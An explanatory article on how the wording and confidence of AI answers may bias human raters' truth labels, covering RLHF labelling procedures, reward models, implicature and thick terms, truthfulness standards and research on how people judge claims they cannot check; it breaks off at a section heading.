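# Whether wording and tone bias human raters' truth judgements of AI answers

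## How human ratings of AI answers are collected and used

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers. Some of these raters (also called annotators or labellers) assign truth labels, which state whether an answer, or one claim in it, is factually correct. Others assign preference labels by choosing the better of two answers or scoring an answer's overall quality. Developers use both kinds of label to compare models and train new ones, so a fault in the labels can end up in the models.

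Suppose a user asks where Mount Kilimanjaro is. One answer reads, "I think it may be in Kenya, but I'm not certain," and another reads, "It is definitely in Kenya." Both name the wrong country, since the mountain is in Tanzania. Would a rater who did not know this mark the two as false equally often?

The two answers are a paired rewrite, meaning that they make the same claim in different wording. The first contains hedges (phrases that express doubt), and the second contains a booster (a phrase that expresses certainty). The second is therefore higher in assertiveness, which is how confidently an answer is phrased, regardless of its accuracy. If the label changes when only the wording has changed, that is a tone effect.

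The tone of an answer can change how readily raters call any claim true, which is response bias, or how well they separate true claims from false ones, which is discernment. Suppose a rater reads 100 true and 100 false claims in hedged wording and calls 70 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones true. If confident wording raises those figures to 80 and 40, response bias has changed but discernment has not, because the gap between the figures is still 40. If the figures had instead gone to 70 and 50, discernment would have dropped. Response bias does little harm to a comparison between models when all the answers have the same tone, but if one model hedges and the other does not, the more confident one receives more "true" labels without making more true claims.

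### From a prompt to a verdict

Every label starts with a prompt, the text a user types. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI took most prompts from customers trying out its earlier models and had its raters write the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the developers then sampled several answers to each prompt. These answers can differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.

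Raters first saw one answer at a time on screen, scored its overall quality from 1 to 7, and ticked yes or no for each fault on a list, including "hallucination", meaning made-up content. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since four ranked answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36.

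*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, released more than 40,000 comparisons and the guidelines used to collect them. Each rater saw two answers from different models and chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither as valid. Raters also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Three to five people judged each pair independently.

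Wang and colleagues then combined the raters' verdicts on each pair into one label. They dropped any pair that even one rater had called invalid, and kept the three verdicts closest to one another on each remaining pair. If those three were still far apart, they discarded the pair; otherwise, they averaged the three verdicts. This removes verdicts from careless raters, but it can also remove those from careful ones. For example, suppose one answer is wrong but confident and the other is right but hedged. Three raters go by impression and favour the wrong answer by 2, 2 and 1 points, while a fourth looks the matter up and favours the right answer by 3. The procedure deletes the fourth verdict and records a preference of about 2 points for the wrong answer.

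High agreement among raters is weak evidence of accuracy, because raters can share a bias. Averaging their verdicts cancels errors that differ from rater to rater, but if most raters favour confident wording, the average will favour it too, and the shared bias will raise agreement. The agreement statistic for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to filtering. InstructGPT's raters, whose verdicts were not filtered this way, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

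### From verdicts to a trained model

Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a stand-in. A reward model is a second AI model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which predicts how much raters would favour that answer. The usual link between rewards and raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

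$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt *x* chooses answer A over answer B, *r* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

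Developers use the same formula to fit the reward model's scores to raters' choices. For each labelled pair they compute a penalty, −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), which is large when the model has scored the rejected answer higher, and they adjust the model to reduce the average penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the formula is useful because it is simple, and that using it doesn't require believing that human values lie on a single scale.

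If raters choose the confident version of the Kilimanjaro answer in 73 out of 100 comparisons, its best-fitting reward is one point higher than that of the hedged version, although the two are equally false. The formula includes how often raters chose each answer but not their reasons.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training hard for high scores can produce answers that exploit the reward model's errors, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever InstructGPT's answers drifted from what the model would have written before this stage. Raters had ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so whatever the reward model had learned from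 the rankings, including any mistakes, affected the scores of answers that no rater had seen. RLHF remains in wide use. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that current reward models penalise hedged answers.

### Overall preference, truth score or claim-by-claim check

How much a rating can tell us about an answer's truth depends on what the rater was asked. An overall preference is the quickest rating to collect and suits tasks with no right answer, such as writing a story, but it combines accuracy with everything else the rater notices. It is also relative, so one answer can be chosen even when both are false. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in November 2026, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

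*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much specific faults lower a text's overall score. One group of raters scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, while a second group marked the same texts for ten faults. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a text that contains them can easily still get a good score.

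Asking about truth separately, as the second group's yes-or-no question on factual errors did, only partly solves the problem. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other fault (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), presumably because false statements are harder to spot than refusals. Their general impression of an answer also affected whether they labelled it as true. Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. In a further experiment, raters missed more factual errors in confidently worded answers.

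In a third format, raters judge each claim in the answer separately. "Kilimanjaro, Africa's highest mountain, rises to 5,895 metres in Kenya" makes three claims, of which the first two are true. An overall truth score reduces this to something like "partly correct", and two raters can choose that score for different reasons. Separate verdicts show where the error is, but they take longer. Answers in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, enough for a dozen claims or more, and each claim may need its own search.

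Ratings collected in one format cannot simply be converted into another. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once side by side and once with a separate score for each answer. Agreement between raters was about the same in both formats. But a rater's choice between two answers matched the choice implied by that rater's own separate scores only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as a match with anything. These figures suggest that a label depends partly on the rating format, though they may not carry over to truth labels because the raters were judging "quality", which the instructions left undefined.

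### What raters were told about truth

OpenAI published an excerpt from its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, which told raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions define a truthful output as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". A summary should not add details that are missing from the source text, and an answer should not invent facts or promote conspiracy theories.

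In one example in the excerpt, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer should reject the premise, because Clinton never went to jail, rather than say "It's not totally clear". The instructions thus counted a vague hedge as a failure of truthfulness when the facts are clear. The excerpt covers the opposite fault, a confident statement about something uncertain, only with a general warning against information of "questionable authenticity".

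The excerpt also placed truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. A rater could still put the more helpful answer first if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

These rules applied to the final evaluation of the finished model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness while they were producing the labels used to train the model. The published excerpt is therefore not evidence that raters put truth first when labelling InstructGPT's training data. For any dataset, the relevant instructions are those in force when the raters gave the verdicts being studied.

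NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are longer and cover truth in more detail. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for "Correctness/Completeness" and ticked a separate box if it "contains incorrect information". An answer can lose points on the score either for being false or for leaving something out. The tick box is the closest to a pure truth label, but it does not record which statement was wrong.

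When raters then chose between the answers, overall helpfulness came first and correctness second. The two overlap, because the helpfulness score was meant to take correctness into account, and a fully correct answer was supposed to beat one with a major mistake by the widest margin. Under the guidelines, however, raters were also supposed to weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. In the guidelines' example, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, and an answer that correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city should rank above one that names England with the right date and city. This is sensible for a preference label, but it means that the preferred answer may contain more false statements than the other.

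Several smaller rules bear on tone. When a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that deals with the uncertainty. If two answers are tied, they should lean slightly towards the shorter one. Hedging adds words, so when raters compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same true claim, the tie-break can favour the unhedged version even if they have no psychological bias against hedging.

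*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's previous release, presents raters' written justifications as a sign that such guidance kept their attention on substance. When a language model sorted the justifications, only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned flattering or echoing the user. These figures are good evidence of what raters thought they should write. But a rater who found an answer more believable because it sounded sure would probably write that it was more accurate, and that justification would be counted as substantive.

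### Time, expertise and access to search

A rater's ability to find a false statement depends on how much time they have, what they know and what they may look up. Time is the hardest of these to document. The InstructGPT screen displayed a running total of the time spent, so time was measured, but the display doesn't show whether it was limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists time pressure among the ordinary conditions of preference labelling and warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process.

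OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected them for how well they recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, and how well they wrote answers to sensitive requests. It did not select for skill at checking facts. Of the 19 who answered a survey, nine in ten had a university degree, but OpenAI did not match raters to prompts in their own fields.

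HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. It required a relevant degree for science and mathematics and software engineering work experience for code, but had no such requirement for general questions, which made up nearly half of the dataset. The raters also skipped every request for medical, legal or financial advice, so a reward model trained on these labels learned nothing directly from human judgements in these areas, where false answers can do serious harm.

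The guidelines encouraged raters to check facts with a search engine, as long as the sources were free to read, but did not allow AI tools. Searching was not required, and the released preferences do not show which raters searched. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to trust the labels, because a rater who neither knows the facts nor looks them up has little to judge by except how the answer reads.

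### How developers build labels in 2025 and 2026

AI models now do much of the routine judging. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI judgement at under one cent. In the simplest setup, a language model reads two answers and picks the better one. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version of this method, a model chose between answers based on a written principle, which could be something like "Is the answer truthful?" The mix of human and AI labels used for the latest commercial models is not public.

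Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have systematic faults. But averaging over many raters only reduces noise, and does not remove an effect of tone that the raters share. Lambert also warns in the same book that human preference data carry subtle biases, including a preference for length and flattery, which pass easily into the trained model.

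Some answers in mathematics and programming can be scored without a human rater, because a program can compare the final result with a known solution or run the code to see whether it works. Developers call this score a verifiable reward. Tone does not affect it, since the program checks only the result and not the prose around it. Few of the questions people ask chatbots can be checked this way.

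For the rest, developers increasingly use rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for one prompt, each covering an aspect such as factual correctness, tone or presentation. An AI judge then applies the criteria to the answer. Separate criteria should in principle keep accuracy apart from style, but a single criterion can combine the two. In a sample rubric that Lambert reprints, for a request about museum artifacts, one item is whether the response "clearly and accurately communicates information" in an organised way, and a judge can assess most of that without checking any facts.

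People still write many of these criteria, and they are increasingly specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate, and platforms such as Mercor placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees in the same workforce. One worker in 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) joined a project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and the workers had monitoring software on their computers and did not know which company the work was for. The same worker later had to grade conversations on criteria that included whether the chatbot's tone was suitable.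 Many raters judge tone because the job requires it, so a buyer who also wants their judgement of truth has to ask for it separately.

Human judgements of truth therefore enter at fewer points than in 2022, but each now has more influence. People supply the reference answers for the tests that developers use to measure accuracy, and Lambert considers them essential for establishing what is true and for problems at the edge of what models can do. Some recent pipelines send the hard cases to human raters and leave the rest to AI. Human preferences also shape the automatic judges. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports, and rewards it when its rubric gives the report that human raters preferred a higher score than the one they rejected. Only this part of the reward is based directly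 on human comparisons of reports; other parts check the rubric's format and general quality. If those raters favoured more confidently worded reports, the training would reward rubrics that score such reports higher, and an AI judge would then apply those rubrics to reports that no person had read.

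## Deciding what a rater should call true

To call a truth label biased, we first have to decide what the label should have been. In its instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked for answers that are accurate and do not mislead, but a sentence can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a mayor mentions in an interview that she met a property developer, and the meeting was already listed on her public calendar. An AI answer reads, "The mayor admitted meeting the developer." She did meet the developer and say so, but "admitted" implies that she had something to hide. A rater may mark the sentence false because they reject that implied claim or because they are reacting to the accusing tone. Only the second reason is a bias, but the label is the same in both cases.

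### What a sentence states and what it implies

The German logician Gottlob Frege separated the part of a sentence that can be true or false, which he called the thought, from the rest of its content, which he called colouring (*Färbung*). In an 1897 manuscript he held that "cur" has exactly the same sense as "dog". On this view, a rater who accepts "A dog bit the postman" should also accept "A cur bit the postman", because only the colouring differs. Frege was interested in logic, where colouring doesn't matter, and *Représentation, coloration et éclairage dans la philosophie du langage de Gottlob Frege* points out that he discussed colouring only in the margins of his major texts.

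Reports of what people think or say pose a problem for Frege's rule. "Tom believes that dogs are adorable" may be true when "Tom believes that curs are adorable" seems false. Similarly, an AI answer that says a politician condemned "the regime" may misreport them if they only ever said "the government".

Wording can also convey a further claim that is true or false. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of someone who asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has stated only that the friend has not been to prison, but has suggested that he is the type to steal. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature. Many implicatures arise because listeners expect speakers to be relevant, orderly and as informative as the conversation requires, and to have adequate evidence for what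 they say. Others come from the conventional meaning of a word. "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" commits the speaker to the view that bravery follows from being English, but Grice did not want to call the sentence strictly false if bravery does not follow.

If "admitted" works like "therefore", the sentence about the mayor is literally true but has a false implicature. A rater who marks it false breaks a rule to judge only literal content, but has noticed something a reader would want to know.

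### Separating a rejected implication from a reaction to tone

A speaker can often withdraw an implicature without taking back the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of adding "I do not mean to imply" that there is any doubt, after which the original statement can still be true. This suggests a way to investigate a doubtful label, which is to show comparable groups of raters different versions of the sentence:

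- **Neutral:** "The mayor said that she had met the developer."
- **Loaded:** "The mayor admitted meeting the developer."
- **Loaded, with the implication withdrawn:** "The mayor admitted meeting the developer, which was neither secret nor improper."

If raters mark the neutral version false, they are disputing the fact or do not know it. If they accept the neutral version but reject the loaded one, the third version helps to show why. They were probably rejecting the implied claim if most of them call the third version true, and the word "admitted" is the more likely cause if most still call it false. The added clause also softens the tone, so a useful control is a fourth version with an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as "which took place on a Tuesday".

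It also matters whether the implied claim is false. If the mayor had concealed the meeting, "admitted" would be a fair description and would imply nothing false. Asking raters to write down what is false, and what would be correct, gives further evidence of why they rejected an answer. A rater who writes "the meeting was on her calendar" has identified a false implication, but one who writes "this is unfair to the mayor" may have reacted only to the tone. As with the justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, however, the written reason may not be the real one.

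### Words that describe and evaluate at once

An editor can replace "admitted" with "said" and keep the fact, but a neutral replacement for "cruel" is harder to find. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "rude" and "generous" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate. If an answer calls a prison policy cruel and a rater thinks the policy is harsh but justified, it is unclear whether the rater should label the answer false.

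According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the most widely accepted view is that the evaluation is part of what such a sentence states. This view explains why it sounds contradictory to call an act "cruel and not bad in any way for it". Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, defends a version in which many thick terms entail an evaluation, much as "bachelor" entails "unmarried". The rater who considers the policy justified could then consistently call the sentence false.

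The opposing view is that the evaluation accompanies the statement without affecting its truth. Its defenders point to people who object to the word "chaste" because they see nothing good in sexual restraint. Such people avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", so the word seems to convey praise even when nobody is asserting that she is chaste. Speakers also seem able to set the praise aside by remarking that Isolde "can be truthfully and neutrally described as being chaste", whether or not that is a good thing. Kyle replies that objectors may dislike "Isolde isn't chaste" because it suggests that she is unchaste, which is a separate implicature.

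Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, had 779 English speakers rate from 1 to 9 whether a speaker had contradicted herself. Some participants read statements in which the speaker called someone rude, for example, and then added, "by that I am not saying something negative". Others read ordinary implicatures ("Zoe ate some of the cookies", with the speaker denying any suggestion that some were left) or strict entailments (the speaker called something a couch but would not call it furniture).

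| What the speaker took back | Average contradiction rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Implicature that depends on the context | 2.70 |
| Implicature that holds in most contexts | 3.04 |
| Praise in a positive term, applied to behaviour | 5.98 |
| Criticism in a negative term, applied to behaviour | 7.29 |
| Strict entailment | 7.33 |

For most people, the criticism in a negative thick term is nearly as hard to take back as part of a definition. "Cruel" scored 8.05 when applied to behaviour, about the same as the couch (8.07), while "honest" scored only 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people may be less willing to let a speaker withdraw criticism than praise, since criticism damages reputations. If so, the ratings for negative words partly measure social disapproval. The results count against treating the evaluation as an ordinary conversational implicature, but they do not establish that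 it affects whether a sentence is true, because some implications that come from a word's conventional meaning, like the one in Grice's "therefore", are also hard to cancel.

Haas, in *Lying with Slurs and Other Evaluative Terms*, proposes asking about lies instead, because people's verdicts on truth are so unstable for such words. If Sally knows that Sam is modestly dressed but tells a puritanical friend that Sam's outfit is "lewd", she is lying. Suppose instead that James's outfit really is overtly sexual, and Sally, who has no objection to it, calls it "lewd" to make her friend think she disapproves. Haas judges that Sally has misled her friend but not lied, and infers that the disapproval is not part of what she asserted. This argument depends on the reader sharing that intuition, and Haas offers no experiment on "lewd". The lie test is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because lying in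 this sense requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false.

A rater might also refuse to answer "true" because a sentence contains a slur. Haas notes that many people won't affirm such a sentence even when its target belongs to the group in question, because agreeing feels like sharing the speaker's contempt. Yet *On the Descriptive and Expressive Function of Derogatory Group Labels* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with invented words in which derogatory labels indicated group membership much as neutral labels did. A rater can therefore understand the factual claim and still be unwilling to endorse the sentence. A separate box for offensive wording lets such a rater object to the slur without answering "false".

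"Regime" is an easier case than "cruel", at least in a sentence like "The regime raised fuel prices." The word suggests that the government is illegitimate or repressive, but the sentence asserts only that the government raised prices, and someone who objects to the word probably wouldn't deny that. In "The policy was cruel", the evaluation is itself what the sentence asserts. People who collect labels don't have to resolve the philosophical dispute, but they do need a rule for such sentences. One workable rule is that raters check the facts behind the evaluation, such as how a prison treats its inmates, and record the evaluation itself as a judgement, not as true or false.

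### What ordinary speakers call true

Without a rule, raters will not all separate literal truth from implication. Douven and Krżyzanowska (2019), in *The semantics-pragmatics interface*, gave 290 English speakers 24 sentences that standard theories count as literally true but that imply something false. One was "President Obama has one daughter". Obama has two, so he does have one, but the sentence suggests he has only one. One group judged whether each sentence was true, another whether it was believable, and a third whether it was "assertable" (fit to state).

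The group judging truth accepted about 62% of the sentences, compared with about 60% for the group judging assertability and 63% for the group judging believability. If people kept literal truth apart from implication, the truth group should have accepted far more sentences than the assertability group. A second experiment, with 298 people and a seven-point scale, again found no overall difference in how people answered the three questions. So asking "Is this true?" does not by itself lead people to disregard what a sentence implies.

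Acceptance depended on the type of implication. Participants called sentences true 77% of the time when the events were in a misleading order ("Kate Middleton gave birth to a son and she married Prince William"), but only 32% of the time when the number was too low, as in the sentence about Obama's daughter. The low figure may have another explanation, since some linguists think that "one" literally means "exactly one", which would make that sentence false.

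Individual participants were not consistent either. Of the 95 people in the truth group, 38 called at least 70% of the sentences true, three called at least 70% false, and the other 54 fell in between. Ignoring one kind of implication mostly did not predict ignoring another, so a short screening test is unlikely to identify "literal" raters. Douven and Krzyżanowska used deliberately strange sentences and did not define truth, so clear instructions with examples might produce more uniform labels. If a dataset's instructions did not mention implications, some of the sentences labelled "false" may well be literally true.

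### Confidence as a claim about evidence

Words that express certainty can also change what a sentence claims. Suppose investigators conclude that a ship's captain probably caused a collision, and the captain did cause it. "The captain caused the collision" is true. "The captain certainly caused the collision" adds the false claim that the evidence leaves no room for doubt. A rater who marks the plain version true and the other false is not showing a bias against confident wording. The plain version does suggest that the speaker has adequate evidence, as Grice's rules of conversation require, but this implicature is not part of the statement.

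A booster such as "definitely" can be accurate. The evidence that Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania is conclusive, so "Kilimanjaro is definitely in Tanzania" and "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" should receive the same label. If raters label them differently, that is a tone effect. To interpret a difference between the labels for confident and plain versions, researchers need to know how strong the evidence is as well as what the right answer is.

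A hedged statement such as "The captain may have caused the collision" is true as long as the evidence leaves the possibility open, even if the captain turns out to be innocent. Raters need to judge "may" against what is publicly known rather than what the chatbot knows, because otherwise a badly informed chatbot could truthfully say that Kilimanjaro may be in Kenya. "I think" is ambiguous because it can introduce a claim about the world or report the speaker's state of mind. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet, suggests reading "I think the sun is bright" as a claim about the sun unless the system has clearly ruled that reading out.

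Evans and colleagues also make confidence part of their standard. They argue that a statement more likely true than false could still be unacceptable if it sounded much more certain than it should. On disputed questions, evaluators could fault an unqualified claim such as "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment", but allow a version that acknowledges the disagreement among experts. They would even permit an AI system to say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They want to keep evaluators from suppressing unpopular views that may turn out to be right. Labels collected under this standard will favour hedged answers by design, so they should not be used to measure only whether the underlying claims are true.

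### One statistic under three labelling schemes

Suppose a city recorded 10 murders in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Its yearly total has varied between 8 and 15 over the past decade, and cities of similar size average 40. Three AI answers report the same figures:

- **Neutral:** "The city recorded 12 murders in 2025, compared with 10 in 2024."
- **Approving:** "The city recorded an impressively low 12 murders in 2025, compared with 10 in 2024."
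- **Alarming:** "Murders in the city soared to 12 in 2025, compared with 10 in 2024."

Four raters read the alarming version. The table gives the label each would choose if told to judge only literal truth and ignore the connotation of "soared", to choose between "true", "false" and "misleading", or to score fact and framing separately.

| Rater's opinion of the alarming version | Literal truth only | True, false or misleading | Fact and framing |
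|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: the figures and the wording are fine | True | True | True, fair |
| Ben: the figures are right, but the rise is within the normal range | True | Misleading | True, slanted |
| Carla: the figures are right, but emotive words don't belong in a report on murders | True | Misleading | True, slanted |
| Dev: the 2025 figure was 11, and "soared" exaggerates | False | False | False, slanted |

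Under the literal scheme, Ana, Ben and Carla appear to agree completely. The scheme is useful for checking figures, but it hides that Ben noticed the sentence gives a false impression. It also depends on raters following the instruction about "soared". If Ben treats the word as a factual claim about the size of the rise, he will answer "false", and his label will look the same as Dev's.

The three-way scheme records Ben's objection, but gives the same label to Carla, who has not identified anything false. Ana and Ben also appear to disagree about truth, even though they accept the same figures. Dev shares Ben's objection to "soared" but can choose only one label, and "false" does not record the objection.

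Separate scores show that three of the raters agree on the figures and three object to the framing, but not why they object, so Ben and Carla still look alike. They differ on the approving version. Ben considers "impressively low" fair because similar cities have more than three times as many murders, while Carla marks it "slanted" too. Under the literal scheme, both would call this version "true", so that scheme hides the difference between them in every version. Under the three-way scheme, Ben would answer "true" and Carla "misleading".

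All the raters except Dev would pass the neutral version under any of the schemes. But a reader could conclude from it that the city is becoming more dangerous, because it compares 2025 with a single year and leaves out the decade before. A framing score that covers only word choice will miss this. It is better to ask the rater to write down what false conclusion, if any, a reader would draw. Ben could then name one for the alarming version, though Carla probably could not. Even with separate questions, a rater's answers may not be independent. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, raters let their general impression of a text affect their verdicts on its facts.

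### The *Truthful AI* standards and fact-checkers' scales

Evans and colleagues distinguish two targets for AI systems. Narrow truthfulness means not stating falsehoods. Broad truthfulness also requires not using true statements to mislead, being clear and informative, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They build their standard on the narrow version because the broad one is too vague to enforce consistently. All three sentences about murders could pass under the narrow version.

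"Truthful AI" proposes a standard that prohibits "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. The standard does not require perfect accuracy. Negligence matters when deciding whether to penalise a developer, but a rater labelling truth only has to judge whether the statement is false, since an error is still an error even if no existing system could have avoided it.

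For that judgement, evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. They would split a long answer into claims and judge each in the context of the earlier ones. If a claim is ambiguous, they would score each interpretation and weight it by how likely listeners are to read the claim that way. *Truthful AI* uses the example of "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height but not of volume. The same method could be extended to "soared". If 60% of readers take the alarming version to mean only that murders rose from 10 to 12 (accuracy 1), and 40% take it to mean that the rise was abnormal (accuracy 0), the score is

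$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

If the percentages were reversed, the score would fall to 0.4 with no change in the facts. Raters cannot reliably guess these percentages, so someone would have to ask readers how they understood the sentence. Evans and colleagues recommend keeping interpretation separate from evaluation, partly so that all evaluators judge the same claims. In the example, one person would decide whether "soared" claims an abnormal rise before others checked whether the rise was abnormal.

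Averaging accuracy scores over many claims can hide serious errors. Five claims with an accuracy of 0.8 each fall short by 0.2, for a total of 1, the same as one outright falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest raising each shortfall to a power, (1 − accuracy)<sup>*a*</sup>, to give severe falsehoods more weight. With *a* = 3, the five minor inaccuracies add up to 0.04, while the outright falsehood still counts as 1.

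Fact-checkers who use graded scales also allow for partial truth. The American organisation PolitiFact, for example, has six grades: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. A statement can get a middle grade such as Half True because part of it is wrong or because it leaves out important details. An accuracy score of 0.6 is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that a clear claim has a 60% chance of being true, or that a sentence is true on one reading and false on another.

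A published fact-check comes with an article that explains the grade, but a dataset that keeps only the grade loses the explanation. For AI answers, it is therefore safer to store a verdict on each literal claim, along with any false conclusion the wording suggests. A developer can calculate a grade from those records later and still see the reasons for it.

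## How people judge claims they cannot check

A clear definition of "true" is little help to raters who do not know the facts. Few people know whether a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can, but most will answer if asked in a questionnaire. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, usually by asking students to rate the truth of obscure statements.

*Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020), a review of this research, sorts the cues people use into three groups. People start with an expectation about how often claims are true, they treat feelings such as ease of reading as evidence, and they compare the claim with what they remember, including who made it. These cues generally improve accuracy, but they mislead people when something changes the cue and not the facts, as rewording might.

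### Expectations, knowledge and opinions

Most of what people hear in a day is true, so it is reasonable to lean towards "true" when in doubt. This lean is a form of response bias. In Brashier and Marsh's experiments, ratings of unfamiliar claims averaged 0.30 points above the midpoint of a six-point scale.

Rejecting a claim may also take more effort than accepting it. In a 1990 experiment by Gilbert, Krull and Malone, participants read supposed translations of words from Hopi, a Native American language, each followed by the tag "true" or "false". Sometimes a sound interrupted them just after the tag appeared. Interrupted participants later remembered some false translations as true, but did not make the opposite mistake. A distracted rater might also mistake false claims for true ones.

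People often miss errors that they know enough to catch. Many answer the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" without objecting that the ark was Noah's. They accept a sentence that partly matches what they remember, and they notice fewer such errors when the question is easy to read. A rater similarly has to spot a wrong detail in a text that otherwise makes sense.

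People's own opinions also affect how they judge claims. In another study that Brashier and Marsh describe, participants read an essay in favour of capital punishment and judged how believable it was. Their judgements depended on their own views when the print was easy to read, but not when it was hard to read.

### Who is speaking

A reader who cannot check a claim can still consider who made it. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, tested how much the source affects perceived truth. In two experiments, Norwegian students rated 60 statements on topics such as health and education. Each statement appeared with an expert source such as the University of Oslo, a private person with an unrelated occupation, or no source. A third experiment used German headlines and compared real news outlets with invented ones. In the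 second and third experiments, participants had seen half of the statements earlier in the session.

| Average truth rating (1–6) | Credible source | No source | Lay or invented source | Seen before | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.73 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| Experiment 3 | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

In Experiment 2, the source changed ratings by up to 0.67 points and repetition changed them by 0.17. The two effects were additive, so people still relied on familiarity even when they had a credible source.

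Following experts improves discernment if the experts are usually right. These experiments cannot show whether it did, because Nadarevic and colleagues assigned the sources and did not check which statements were true. Citing sources is a particular risk in AI answers because a chatbot can attach "according to the World Health Organization" to a false claim as easily as to a true one, and a rater who does not open the source may believe the claim because of the name alone. The phrase also adds a claim about what the organisation said, so two answers that differ in this way are not a paired rewrite.

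In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) found no link between how trusting people are and how often they call statements true, in three studies with 679 participants. In the first study, 265 adults living in the UK filled in a questionnaire about trust and later judged 37 ambiguous statements. The more trusting among them expected fewer people to lie, but did not answer "true" more often.

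Participants differed in how readily they said "true". They accepted 19 of the 37 statements on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If everyone had the same tendency to say "true", chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3. Raters therefore probably differ in response bias, but a questionnaire about trust will not identify the credulous ones.

### From easy processing to a verdict of "true"

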